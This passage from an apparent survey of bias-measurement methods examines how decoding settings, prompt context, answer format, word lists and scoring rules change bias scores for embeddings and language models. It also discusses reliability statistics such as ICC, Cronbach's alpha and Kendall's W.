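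Part of this instability may come from using a ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average toxicity is 0.018 for Sikhism and 0.001 for Hinduism, which gives a ratio of 18. If longer texts add 0.005 to both averages, the ratio falls to 3.8 (0.023 divided by 0.006), while the difference stays at 0.017. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether output length affects bias because one divides the averages and the other subtracts them.

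Changing the temperature could reverse the measured gender bias. When GPT-2 generated 10 new tokens, its texts were more toxic for men at a temperature of 0.6 and more toxic for women at 1.0.

Akyürek and colleagues then varied several choices at once for GPT-3. The table gives the toxicity of texts about women divided by that of texts about men, as scored by two widely used classifiers. The templates are short openings such as "The woman is the most".

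| Prompts | Temperature | New tokens | Detoxify | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia openings | 1.0 | 10 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
| Wikipedia openings | 1.0 | 30 | 1.62 | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia openings | 0.6 | 10 | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia openings | 0.6 | 30 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| Templates | 1.0 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Templates | 1.0 | 30 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Templates | 0.6 | 10 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Templates | 0.6 | 30 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

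On the Wikipedia openings, decoding made little difference compared with the choice of classifier. At all four settings, Detoxify gave higher toxicity for women and Perspective for men. On the templates, the classifiers agreed on the direction, but Detoxify's ratio ranged from 1.22 to 1.88. Each figure comes from only five texts per prompt and has no margin of error, so chance may account for some of the variation.

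In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) generated 100 continuations for each prompt and setting with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a model with a design similar to GPT-3's. They measured the share of texts with negative sentiment and the share with negative regard, meaning that the text shows a low opinion of the group. With top-k sampling, the share of GPT-2's texts showing negative regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 per cent when only k changed.

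The favoured group could change as well. GPT-2's output switched from favouring Christians to favouring Muslims at a top-p of about 0.65. In GPT-Neo, the favoured group switched between Black and white people at a k of about 250.

Differences between groups generally shrank as the settings allowed more variety. As the temperature rose, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard went from 15.6 to 28.1 per cent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 per cent for men. The gap narrowed from 11.0 to 4.8 percentage points because the share rose for both groups, but more for women. A developer who reported only the gap could present this as an improvement.

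Dhamala and colleagues found that the defaults of a popular software library were not always the best choice for fairness. This conclusion depends on how one defines fairness, such as equal shares of negative texts across groups or a low share for every group. It doesn't identify a setting that makes the measurement most accurate.

Their survey of ten earlier fairness papers found little standardisation in decoding settings. Three papers didn't report theirs. The others used settings such as a top-p of 0.9, a temperature of 1.0, or a k of 40 with a temperature of 0.7. Given the reversals in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a difference between two of those papers' results could come entirely from decoding.

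### Temperature in newer models

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are poor guides to current models, which have had much more training in following instructions. More recent tests suggest that temperature often matters less, at least when models choose from a list of answers.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, gave models the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated options from StereoSet and asked which one most people would consider typical. They tested six models on 50 items in 360 contexts, at three temperatures. The table gives the share of answers that matched the stereotype:

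| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.725 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.723 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.715 | 0.714 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.672 |

The scores of four models changed by 0.004 or less. One likely reason is that these models gave one option a probability close to 1 on most questions. If a model gives an option a probability of 0.99, it picks that option about 99 times in 100 at a temperature of 1 and every time at 0, so the score hardly changes. A longer text involves hundreds of choices, many of them much less certain, so these results don't show that temperature has little effect on essays or stories.

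Grok's share fell by 0.107 between temperature 0 and temperature 1, more than the range across the six models at temperature 0. Its share was the second highest at temperature 0 and the lowest at temperature 1, so comparing Grok with the other models would lead to opposite conclusions at two ordinary settings.

Pandey and Chhetri (2026) found that sampling settings had a moderate effect on bias scores in a study of stereotypes about Nepali society. Seven models rated their agreement with stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair as biased if the stereotyped sentence got the higher rating. On a sample of 405 pairs, the biased share rose from 0.36 at a temperature of 0 to 0.43 at a temperature of 1. Raising top-p from 0.3 to 1 increased the share from 0.364 to 0.414.

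The scoring rule might produce some of this rise by itself. It counts a pair with two equal ratings as unbiased. If a higher temperature adds random variation to the ratings, it breaks those ties, and about half of the tied pairs then count as biased. If 14 per cent of the pairs were tied at temperature 0, breaking all the ties at random would raise the share by 7 percentage points, the whole observed increase. Pandey and Chhetri also found that the average strength of the preference rose slightly, from 25 to 27 points, so ties may not be the full explanation.

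Their second measure barely changed with temperature. The models completed sentences from their first six words, and between 74.0 and 75.5 per cent of the completions counted as stereotyped at every temperature. But the published figures are inconsistent. A completion was supposed to count only if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence exceeded 0.7. If three quarters of them had met that threshold, the average similarity would have been at least 0.5, yet Pandey and Chhetri report an average of about 0.22. The measure's stability is therefore weak evidence that temperature has no effect on completions.

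Some models don't allow such tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, accepted only its default temperature of 1. Outsiders could measure its bias at that setting, which its customers also used, but they couldn't find out how much the result depended on temperature.

### Context and answer format

The wording around a test item is also a setting, and for current models it often affects the score more than temperature does. Most benchmarks present each item alone, which is a default just as a window of 5 words is.

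Basu and Chakraborty kept the answer options the same but varied the place, the year, the style of speech and whether the observer was similar to the person addressed. At temperature 0, describing the observer as dissimilar raised the share of stereotyped answers by 13.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 11.7 for Grok, but only 0.1 for Claude. Presenting the statement as gossip rather than direct speech raised that share significantly for five of the six models, by 3 to 7 points. But on a larger test with 4,229 items, gossip lowered it for some Llama and Mistral models.

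Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share for all six models, by up to 9.1 points, and the increase was significant for four. On the larger test, the increase was significant for all eight models. This may not be a fault, because the models are asked what most people would consider typical, and they may have learned that stereotypes were more widespread in 1990. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their score may measure knowledge of stereotypes rather than biased behaviour. Their results still show that a score from one context can't be assumed to apply in others.

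Context can also change a model's answers without adding relevant information. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026; not the Kumar who wrote the translation test) asked five open models to choose "he" or "she" for a person of unknown gender. One item reads: "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair." The researchers then put a sentence before it in which the same mechanic tells the customer that "her car" or "his car" will be ready in the morning, which indicates the customer's gender but not the mechanic's.

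Without the extra sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated significantly with people's ratings of how female each role is. Adding the sentence weakened or eliminated most of these correlations, and the pronoun for the other person became the best predictor of the answer in most of the models. A researcher who used only the isolated sentences would therefore conclude that the models follow gender stereotypes, a conclusion that results from the longer version mostly don't support.

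Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each model had a fixed tendency for every sentence, which the context only pushed up or down. If so, researchers could correct a score for the effect of the context. Depending on the model, 19 to 52 per cent of the sentence pairs did not fit this explanation, even after allowing for models simply repeating the earlier pronoun. The order in which the prompt listed "he" and "she" affected this result too. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs failed the test in one order and only 3 per cent in the other.

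Instructions in the prompt can also raise a bias score, even when they are meant to make the model fairer. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) had four models write programs for 343 tasks, such as selecting suitable applicants for a job. They counted a program as biased if changing only a person's gender, religion or other protected attribute changed the program's decision. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to adopt the role of a fair programmer, increased the bias. A test without such instructions could therefore underestimate the bias of a product that uses them.

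The answer format is another setting to choose. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had three small models answer each of 360 gender questions from BBQ by multiple choice, on an agreement scale and in free text. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is scared of failing because maths is too hard. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" in the multiple-choice format but answered "The boy" in free text. On the agreement scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths.

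Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Multiple choice pushes a model to choose an answer, while free text lets it avoid the question. The agreement scale can also hide preferences, because strong answers in opposite directions can average out to zero. The low free-text scores may also come partly from the scoring, because another language model classified the replies and grouped refusals and irrelevant answers with "unknown", which counts as unbiased.

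Even within multiple choice, changing the order of the options sometimes changed the apparent direction of the bias. The order varies across BBQ's standard items without a fixed scheme, so BBQ's published scores may partly reflect the order used for each question.

These three models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent. Merzlyakova and colleagues also point out that changing the format can change the task. Rating one statement about a boy is a different problem from choosing between a boy and a girl, so a model could reasonably respond differently. The model would then have no single level of gender bias to measure, and a researcher would have to choose the format closest to the use in question.

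### Reporting a range of settings

Since no one can identify the correct settings, several of these researchers recommend reporting scores for many different settings. Akyürek and colleagues propose a table with a row for each combination of prompts and decoding settings and a column for each metric and classifier. Other researchers can then add rows for new prompts or columns for new metrics. Dhamala and colleagues advise testing several decoding settings and documenting all of them. Basu and Chakraborty summarise each model by how much its score varies with place, year, style and observer.

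A word's bias score can depend on the model's settings, which limits what a researcher can conclude from it. Suppose "nurse" scores between 0.05 and 0.21 across 25 combinations of window width and vector length, with positive scores meaning female. The researcher can say that "nurse" leans female at every setting tested, but can't defend any single value, such as 0.18, as its bias score. If the scores ran from −0.04 to 0.12, even the direction would depend on the settings, and a study that used only the defaults wouldn't show this.

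The main drawback is the number of texts a model has to generate, because the combinations multiply. Five temperatures, five values of top-p, four output lengths and ten contexts make 1,000 combinations. With 100 prompts and 20 texts for each, a researcher would need 2 million texts per model. Basu and Chakraborty used 54,000 queries per model to test just 50 items in full. Their reduced design, with 74 versions of each of 4,229 items, took about 313,000.

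Each combination requires training the embeddings again. On Valentini's desktop computer, one GloVe training pass over Wikipedia took about 30 minutes, so the 100 passes for a single embedding took about 50 hours. At that speed, testing 25 combinations would take about 52 days, not counting repeats with new random seeds.

Varying one setting at a time requires much less computation, but it misses interactions between settings, such as the one between temperature and output length in GPT-2. Another option for generated text is to draw a random combination of settings for each text. This requires about as many texts as an ordinary test and gives an average score over the whole range of settings and a rough estimate of each setting's effect, but it can't give a precise score for any one combination.

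Akyürek and colleagues leave researchers to judge which settings are plausible for their application and so belong in the range. A narrow range can hide instability, while one that includes vectors of five numbers or incoherent text can make any result look unstable. Researchers could still pick a range that suits their conclusion, so they would need to choose it before seeing the scores, as they would with a single default.

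Bias scores can agree across settings and still be invalid, because the same fault can affect all the settings. On Valentini's shuffled text, skip-gram and GloVe both gave common words strongly male scores. A researcher who checked only whether the two algorithms agreed would have mistaken this error for a robust result.

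## What unannotated text and word lists can and cannot supply

Unannotated text lets researchers study far more language than people could label. Van Loon and colleagues collected 1.12 billion tweets for their study of US metropolitan areas, but the median area had only about 615,000, which is few for training good word vectors. They therefore trained one set of vectors on tweets from every area, then continued the training separately for each area with 500,000 of its tweets. They excluded areas with fewer than 500,000 tweets, which left 214 of 384.

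Training embeddings can take little computing power. van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, trained theirs on news, Wikipedia articles and book reviews using a desktop computer and no graphics processors.

Unannotated text also lets researchers study other languages in their speakers' own words. For a study of Reddit, Sun translated only the search terms, so the Spanish, French and German posts keep their local references and phrasing, unlike items in a translated benchmark.

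The word lists that define the groups and traits still depend on human judgement. A list of female words is a small set of annotations, since someone has labelled each word as female. Labelling 16 words is far less work than labelling a million sentences, but a mistake in one of the 16 can affect every score.

### Where the word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Where they could find out how researchers had chosen the words, they sorted the methods into seven kinds. Some papers used several methods.

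| Source of the words | Papers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 | Unsuitable words slip in without a further check |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 | The words may be rare or mean something else in the new text |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers may trust the list without checking it |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 | The list reflects the researchers' own biases |
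| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 | Someone validated the list for a different kind of text |
| Crowdworkers | 2 | Popular stereotypes enter the list |
| Government population data | 2 | The data are mostly American and use crude categories |

Because seven papers reused earlier lists, agreement between studies may partly reflect shared words.

Some word lists contain the stereotypes that researchers want to measure. One list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", so a text about weight or old age counts as a text about ugliness. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a corpus links women with domestic work would give a positive result partly because the list contains words for women.

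Lists for the same concept can also differ in how well they separate two groups. Antoniak and Mimno ranked a whole vocabulary along the direction that each pair of lists defines, then measured the gap between the two lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair of gender lists with words like "sister" and "brother" scored 0.91, while another with words like "sororal" and "fraternal" scored 0.38. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored only 0.05, which is unsurprising because both included "Harris" and "Robinson".

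One study tested whether the choice of word list could change a conclusion, using the example of a scholar who asks whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. It measured how close each of six lists of female words was to a set of unpleasant words, first in reviews of romances and then in reviews of history and biography. With some lists the two genres looked about the same, and with others they differed a great deal. Some of this variation is expected, since one list consists of jobs stereotyped as female, such as "nanny", and has no reason to match a list of pronouns. But all six lists came from published research, and a scholar could have picked any of them.

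Van der Togt's group repeated Antoniak and Mimno's study with new code and reproduced most of the results, including the disagreement between lists of female words. The original code was not public, so the group had to ask Antoniak about missing details. Antoniak and Mimno had earlier had similar trouble finding the word lists, and they never found the complete list for one paper.

### From two gender words to gender

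The shortest list has one word for each gender. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with ten such pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "gal" and "guy". By one formula, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". By the cosine difference, only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way for all ten pairs.

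That quarter is still far more than chance would produce. If each pair gave a random direction, one occupation in 512 would lean the same way for all ten pairs. The pairs share some information about gender, but each also has its own associations. "Man", for example, can mean a male person, people in general or an exclamation. Capitalising "gal" and "guy" changed their direction so much that it agreed with the lower-case one barely more often than chance, perhaps because "Guy" is also a name.

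The form of the target word also affected the results. With "she" and "he" as the gender words, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. A stereotype about surgeons is unlikely to reverse in the plural, so this difference probably doesn't reflect one.

The standard cosine score averages over several words, which reduces the influence of any one of them. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) compared 94 gendered pairs with a subset of 7 common ones in a test of masked language models. With the shorter list, the scores fell and a couple of results lost significance, but most conclusions held. The choice of sentence template had a much larger effect. Even with longer lists, a measure with one list for women and one for men cannot capture how a text describes anyone who is neither.

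### How much a score depends on the list

In the toy case at the start, "nurse" scored 0.18 with two group words on each side. It would have scored 0 with only "she" and "man", and 0.36 with only "woman" and "he".

Resampling turns this kind of variation into a margin of error. The researcher draws words at random from each list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the old one, then recomputes the score and repeats this many times. In the toy case, the resampled scores have a standard deviation of about 0.09, half the size of the score.

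Mirzaev and colleagues compared direct bias across Reddit communities by resampling both the gender words and the occupations. They used 200-dimensional GloVe vectors throughout, because the number of dimensions also changes the score. With the original word lists, the politics forum appeared more biased than the picture-sharing forum. Once they allowed for the choice of words, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.5). The programming forum still scored higher than the politics forum (p < 0.001).

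Resampling a word list treats it as a random sample of all the words that could represent a gender or a neutral occupation. Researchers don't choose words at random, and resampling can't add words that aren't on the list. If every occupation on the list requires a university degree, the margin of error won't reflect how the result might change if plumbers and cleaners were included. Comparing separately compiled lists, as Antoniak and Mimno recommend, is a better test of how much the result depends on the choice of words.

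*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* keeps the distance between each group word and each trait word as a separate data point instead of averaging first. For a word such as "rabbi", the model estimates four average distances:

- to traits that people stereotypically associate with Jews
- to traits that they associate with other religions
- to ordinary human traits
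- to unrelated words

It also assumes that the averages for different group words come from a common distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall mean. For each average, it gives a range that contains the true value with 89 per cent probability, if the model's assumptions hold.

These ranges were often wide because the lists were short. The list for religion has only 11 stereotyped traits (four for Jews, three for Christians and four for Muslims). In all three embeddings tested, religious words were no closer to their own group's stereotypes than to those of other religions. In the GloVe embedding, gender words were closer to stereotyped jobs than to unrelated words, but no closer than to ordinary human traits. Without the human traits as a control, a researcher could have mistaken a general closeness among words about people for bias.

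The wide ranges may also hide real differences. The model has no term for individual trait words, so if "nurse" is close to every word for a person, the model treats that closeness as noise. The ordinary cosine difference removes this shared closeness by comparing "nurse" directly with "she" and "he".

The paper's simulation without bias is weaker evidence against the older measures than it appears. The paper reports that about 38 per cent of simulated scores were at least as extreme as a Word Embedding Association Test score of 1.27. Standard formulas give a figure below 1 per cent for the setup it describes, which has eight words per group and independent random distances. A misplaced decimal point may explain the difference.

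### What a keyword search finds

Even with good lists, a sentence can contain a group word and a trait without expressing the stereotype. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes using words from mentioning them. One example pairs the statement that Jews are born greedy with a reply that rejects the charge and traces it to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest passage shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words.

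A sentence that says Jews are greedy and a sentence that denies it each add one to the count for "Jews" and "greedy". If 90 of 100 sentences in one corpus assert the stereotype and 90 of 100 in another deny it, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words can be identical in both. The score correctly describes which words occur together, but it doesn't show what the writers believe.

Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, searched for comments in which a group word was followed by a form of "to be" and the comment also contained a stereotyped trait. Annotators found a negative stereotype in 8,078 of the 11,873 comments they labelled, or 68 per cent. The share ranged from 52 per cent for comments about Jews to 87 per cent for comments about Black people. In one comment, the writer complains that somebody "just thinks all blacks are criminals". The phrase "all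 blacks are criminals" is biased, although the comment as a whole isn't. Barikeri and colleagues therefore also labelled the seven words on either side of the group word as a separate text, which is roughly the text that a counting measure with a narrow window uses.

Stricter checks removed many of the posts that a word search found for Sun's collection. The search paired words for women and men, Black and white people, and Christians and Muslims with traits such as "caring" and "untrustworthy". It returned 55,619 posts, and 43,698 remained after Sun removed duplicates and posts in the wrong language. The context checks then removed quotations, replies that oppose a stereotype, ambiguous posts, and posts in which the group word and the trait had no meaningful connection. They also removed very short or deleted posts, which left 26,020. Three native speakers then judged each post, and Sun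 kept it only if all three chose the same stereotype category and agreed whether the stereotype was positive or negative.

| Language | Distinct posts in the right language | After context checks | Three annotators agreed on a stereotype | Share of distinct posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11,353 | 6,733 | 3,615 | 32% |
| Spanish | 11,028 | 7,527 | 3,574 | 32% |
| French | 10,554 | 5,348 | 4,521 | 43% |
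| German | 10,763 | 6,412 | 5,548 | 52% |
| Total | 43,698 | 26,020 | 17,258 | 39% |

The other 61 per cent were not necessarily free of stereotypes. Two annotators may have recognised one that the third did not, or all three may have recognised one but disagreed about whether it was positive. Sun doesn't report how many posts failed for each reason. Still, the keywords alone don't identify stereotypes reliably.

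Differences between languages are a further problem. The searches found slightly more English posts than German ones, but the annotators agreed on a stereotype in about 50% more posts in German. A researcher who compared only the numbers of matches would miss this gap. Part of it may reflect how strict the annotators were, because different people judged each language.

These figures also don't measure how many stereotypes the search missed. For example, it would miss "Don't worry your pretty head about the engine" because the sentence contains neither a group word nor a listed trait. Estimating the number of such posts would require people to read a random sample of Reddit. An open search for associations can help find traits that a prepared list might leave out. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025), which searches text written by language models,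 found such a link between Black people and entrepreneurs.

Generated text raises the same difficulty when a classifier scores it. Akyürek and colleagues looked at GPT-2 texts that a toxicity classifier had rated as highly toxic. One described a bride as the victim of a rape and scored 0.98. Another began with "the ladies", then called a man a fool, and scored 0.88. Both count as toxic texts about women, though neither insults the women it mentions. They give only a few examples, so how often such errors occur is unknown. They suggest adding prompts that state a stereotype and leave out the gender, such as "Math is difficult for", and recording which gender the model supplies.

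### From a corpus to a society

Even a complete list of the stereotypes in a corpus would show only what certain people wrote in a certain place, which is a poor guide to what a society believes or does. People don't mention things in proportion to how often they occur. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* points out that texts mention heads more often than kidneys. Writers may likewise specify "male nurse" because male nurses are unusual, which would make "nurse" look more male than the profession is.

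The writers are also a selected group. Sun took the Australian posts from forums such as Australia, Sydney and Melbourne, and treats a forum as evidence of a community, not of a writer's nationality. All six models Sun tested made more lopsided choices on the Australian items than on the Canadian ones, with averages of 0.279 and 0.220. But the posts differ in topic and wording as well as country, so Sun warns against using the results to rank the two populations by prejudice.

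Van Loon and colleagues' analysis of tweets shows that a large corpus doesn't remove the problem. Their scores followed the relative frequency of Black names, and the share of Black residents in an area explained more than half of the variation in that frequency. The scores therefore reflected who lived in an area more than how residents regarded one another.

### From a corpus to a model

Inferring a model's bias from its training text seems safer, and on average the two are related. For each test item, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to compare how strongly the stereotyped and alternative wordings were associated with the group in samples of the training text. The larger the difference in favor of the stereotyped wording, the more strongly the models tended to prefer it. This correlation was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000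 steps and largely persisted to the end. For models that match images with text, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also reports that the training data predict bias.

A correlation across items doesn't make a model's overall score predictable from its sources. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compared models trained on two text collections and on mixtures of them. The models trained on a single collection had StereoSet scores of 60.97 and 61.92 per cent, but a model trained on a mixture with 75 per cent of the second collection scored 63.49 per cent, higher than any average of the two.

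That result could be partly chance. When only the random seed changed, a smaller model's StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points, so two runs on identical text would typically differ by about a point. Scores for individual categories varied far more, with the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance ranging over 19.44 points across ten seeds. Even a perfect description of the corpus couldn't predict such a score for a particular model.

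*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reports a sharper mismatch between text and model. ClinicalBERT is a masked language model trained further on hospital notes. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from those notes and found 32 significant differences from the predictions for white men. Of these, 21 were in the opposite direction to the difference in word frequency between the groups' notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability after "Black female".

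The evidence doesn't establish Soetan's conclusion that the model generates most of this bias itself. If the notes had no influence on the direction, 21 or more reversals out of 32 would still occur by chance about one time in 18. ClinicalBERT was also trained on other text before it was trained on hospital notes. Soetan counted words in Black patients' notes whether or not the notes mentioned race, but the model could learn only from what was written in them. The audit is better evidence that simple word counts failed to predict this model's associations than that the model reversed them.

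### When a ranking still holds

A defender of these measures can reply that researchers don't need the exact value. They may only want to know whether "nurse" is more strongly associated with women than "surgeon" is, or whether a newspaper's language was more stereotyped in 1950 than in 2000.

Such rankings need more than the identical settings that Mirzaev and colleagues require. Van Loon and colleagues used the same algorithm, word lists and number of tweets for every area, and the ranking of areas still depended mainly on how common Black names were. The group words therefore need similar relative frequencies across corpora, or the researcher has to adjust for the difference. Target words compared within one corpus should also be about equally common, given the effect that Valentini and colleagues found.

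Comparing associations over time also requires words whose meanings have stayed the same. "Computer" was once a job title, often for women, so its association with gender concerns an occupation in 1940 and a machine in 2000. A word list compiled from modern text may also be unsuitable for older newspapers.

The mix of examples in a test set can also reverse a comparison. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tested a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. They measured precision, which for nurses is the share of people classified as nurses who are nurses. On the original test set, the gap in precision between women and men rose with the share of women in an occupation (a correlation of 0.71). When they balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the same classifier produced a correlation of −0.89.

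Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the classifier recognises 90 per cent of female nurses and 70 per cent of male ones, and wrongly labels 20 other women and 5 other men as nurses:

| Test set | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 90 female and 10 male nurses | 81 of 101 (80%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 50 female and 50 male nurses | 45 of 65 (69%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |

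A word's score may also change between two decades of a newspaper because the later decade has more sports pages and fewer obituaries, even if no section describes women or men any differently. Comparing sports pages only with sports pages avoids this.

The difference also has to be larger than the variation between word lists. The gap between Reddit's programming and politics forums met this condition, but the gap between politics and pictures did not. The first result supports only the claim that occupation words lie closer to the gender direction in vectors trained on the programming comments than in those trained on the politics comments. It does not establish whether the people who wrote the programming comments hold stronger stereotypes.

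## Whether measures agree with themselves and with each other

A comparison between two forums or two models is of little use if repeating the measurement would rank them differently. Researchers can check this without knowing any true values by repeating the same measure under slightly different conditions, or by running several measures on the same models, and seeing whether the results agree.

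Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when incidental conditions change. A reliable measure can still be wrong. For example, skip-gram and GloVe both gave common words male scores on shuffled text.

In the standard statistical model, each score consists of a stable part and random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. It limits how accurate a measure can be:

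highest possible correlation with the true value = √reliability

A measure with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with true bias at 0.7 at most. Reliability also limits how well two measures can agree:

expected correlation between two measures of the same thing = √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Two noisy measures can therefore appear to disagree even if both measure the same thing.

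### Four statistics for agreement

Suppose that a test has four items, and that each item gives four models a score from 1 (least biased) to 4 (most biased):

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Split-half reliability compares one half of the test with the other. The models' totals on items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.80 with their totals on items 3 and 4. Shorter tests are noisier, so researchers estimate the full test's reliability with the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), which gives 0.89.

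Cronbach's alpha uses all the items at once. For k items, it is:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the totals)

If the items were uncorrelated, their variances would add up to the variance of the totals and alpha would be 0. Here the item variances add up to 6.67 and the variance of the totals is 18, so alpha is 0.84.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the models rather than disagreement between the items. Here it is 0.57, which is lower than alpha because the ICC describes a single item and alpha describes the total of all four.

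Kendall's W measures how closely rankings agree. If the models had ranked in the same order on all four items, their rank totals would have been 4, 8, 12 and 16. W divides the spread of the actual totals by the spread under perfect agreement, which gives 54/80, or 0.68. Random rankings give an average W of 1 divided by the number of rankings, or 0.25 here, so researchers have to compare W with that value rather than with 0.

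The four columns could also stand for random seeds, scoring formulas or whole tests.

### Random seeds and scoring rules

Du and colleagues used the ICC and alpha to study gender scores in their sets of 32 embeddings. The text came from Wikipedia articles and from two Reddit forums, about science and history. They scored words using 23 gender pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", and three scoring rules:

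- the cosine difference
- relational inner product association (RIPA), which projects a word's vector onto the line between the two gender words without dividing by the length of the word's vector
- a neighbourhood score, which takes the 100 words closest to the target word and subtracts the share that lean female from the share that lean male

Changing the seed made little difference. Most target words and gender pairs had an ICC above 0.6, where a common rule of thumb is that below 0.5 is poor and above 0.75 is good. Rare words were less stable. With skip-gram on Wikipedia, 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary had an ICC below 0.5, ten times the share among 10,000 common words.

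Words chosen to represent the same concept also mostly gave consistent scores, with an alpha of at least 0.7. But consistency depended on the text. The words for mathematics, such as "algebra" and "numbers", gave consistent scores on the science forum but often inconsistent ones on the history forum.

The three rules agreed much less, with low ICCs for most words and most gender pairs. Yet Du and colleagues also report high correlations between the rules' scores for target words: 0.92 between the cosine difference and RIPA, 0.90 between the cosine difference and the neighbourhood score, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbourhood score. They don't reconcile these results, but two features of the ICC could explain the difference.

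The ICC for a word compares its scores across the 23 gender pairs, whereas the correlations compare scores across many words. An invented case shows the difference, with positive scores meaning female:

| Gender pair | "Nurse", rule 1 | "Nurse", rule 2 | "Engineer", rule 1 | "Engineer", rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| woman, man | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
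| gal, guy | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The rules give exactly the same average for each word, so they would rank a long list of such words identically. But for "nurse" alone, they rank the gender pairs in opposite orders, and the ICC is −1.

The ICC is also sensitive to scale. The version that Du and colleagues used for the rules is unaffected by a constant difference between two sets of scores, but it falls when one set is more widely spread than the other. If one rule always gave ten times the score of another, their correlation would be 1 but their ICC would be about 0.20. Cosine differences, projections and shares of neighbours have different natural scales, so these differences could account for much of the disagreement if the scores weren't put on a common scale.

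For a researcher who ranks hundreds of occupations, the choice between these rules may therefore matter less than the low ICCs suggest, but it matters more for someone who studies one word or one gender pair. The high correlations aren't independent support for the rules, though, because the neighbourhood score uses the cosine difference to determine the direction of each neighbour's bias.

### From internal scores to behaviour

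Scores computed from a model's vectors or probabilities would be more persuasive if they predicted how the model behaves in use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* compares the bias of hundreds of programs, built from altered word embeddings, with the embeddings' scores on the Word Embedding Association Test. Some programs performed coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and their bias was the gap in performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Other programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

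For coreference, the scores correlated moderately with the programs' bias when the embeddings came from skip-gram, but not when they came from FastText. For hate speech, no correlation was consistent across the experiments, and some were negative.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of metric being compared often measured different biases. For example, one of the word tests concerned mathematics and the arts, while the coreference sentences concerned occupations. When they took the word lists from the programs' test data, they found moderate to high correlations for coreference but still little or none for hate speech.

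A correlation between two measures can also disappear when the data changes. Orgad and Belinkov re-examined an internal score that had correlated strongly with model behaviour when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When they computed the internal score on different sentences, it explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

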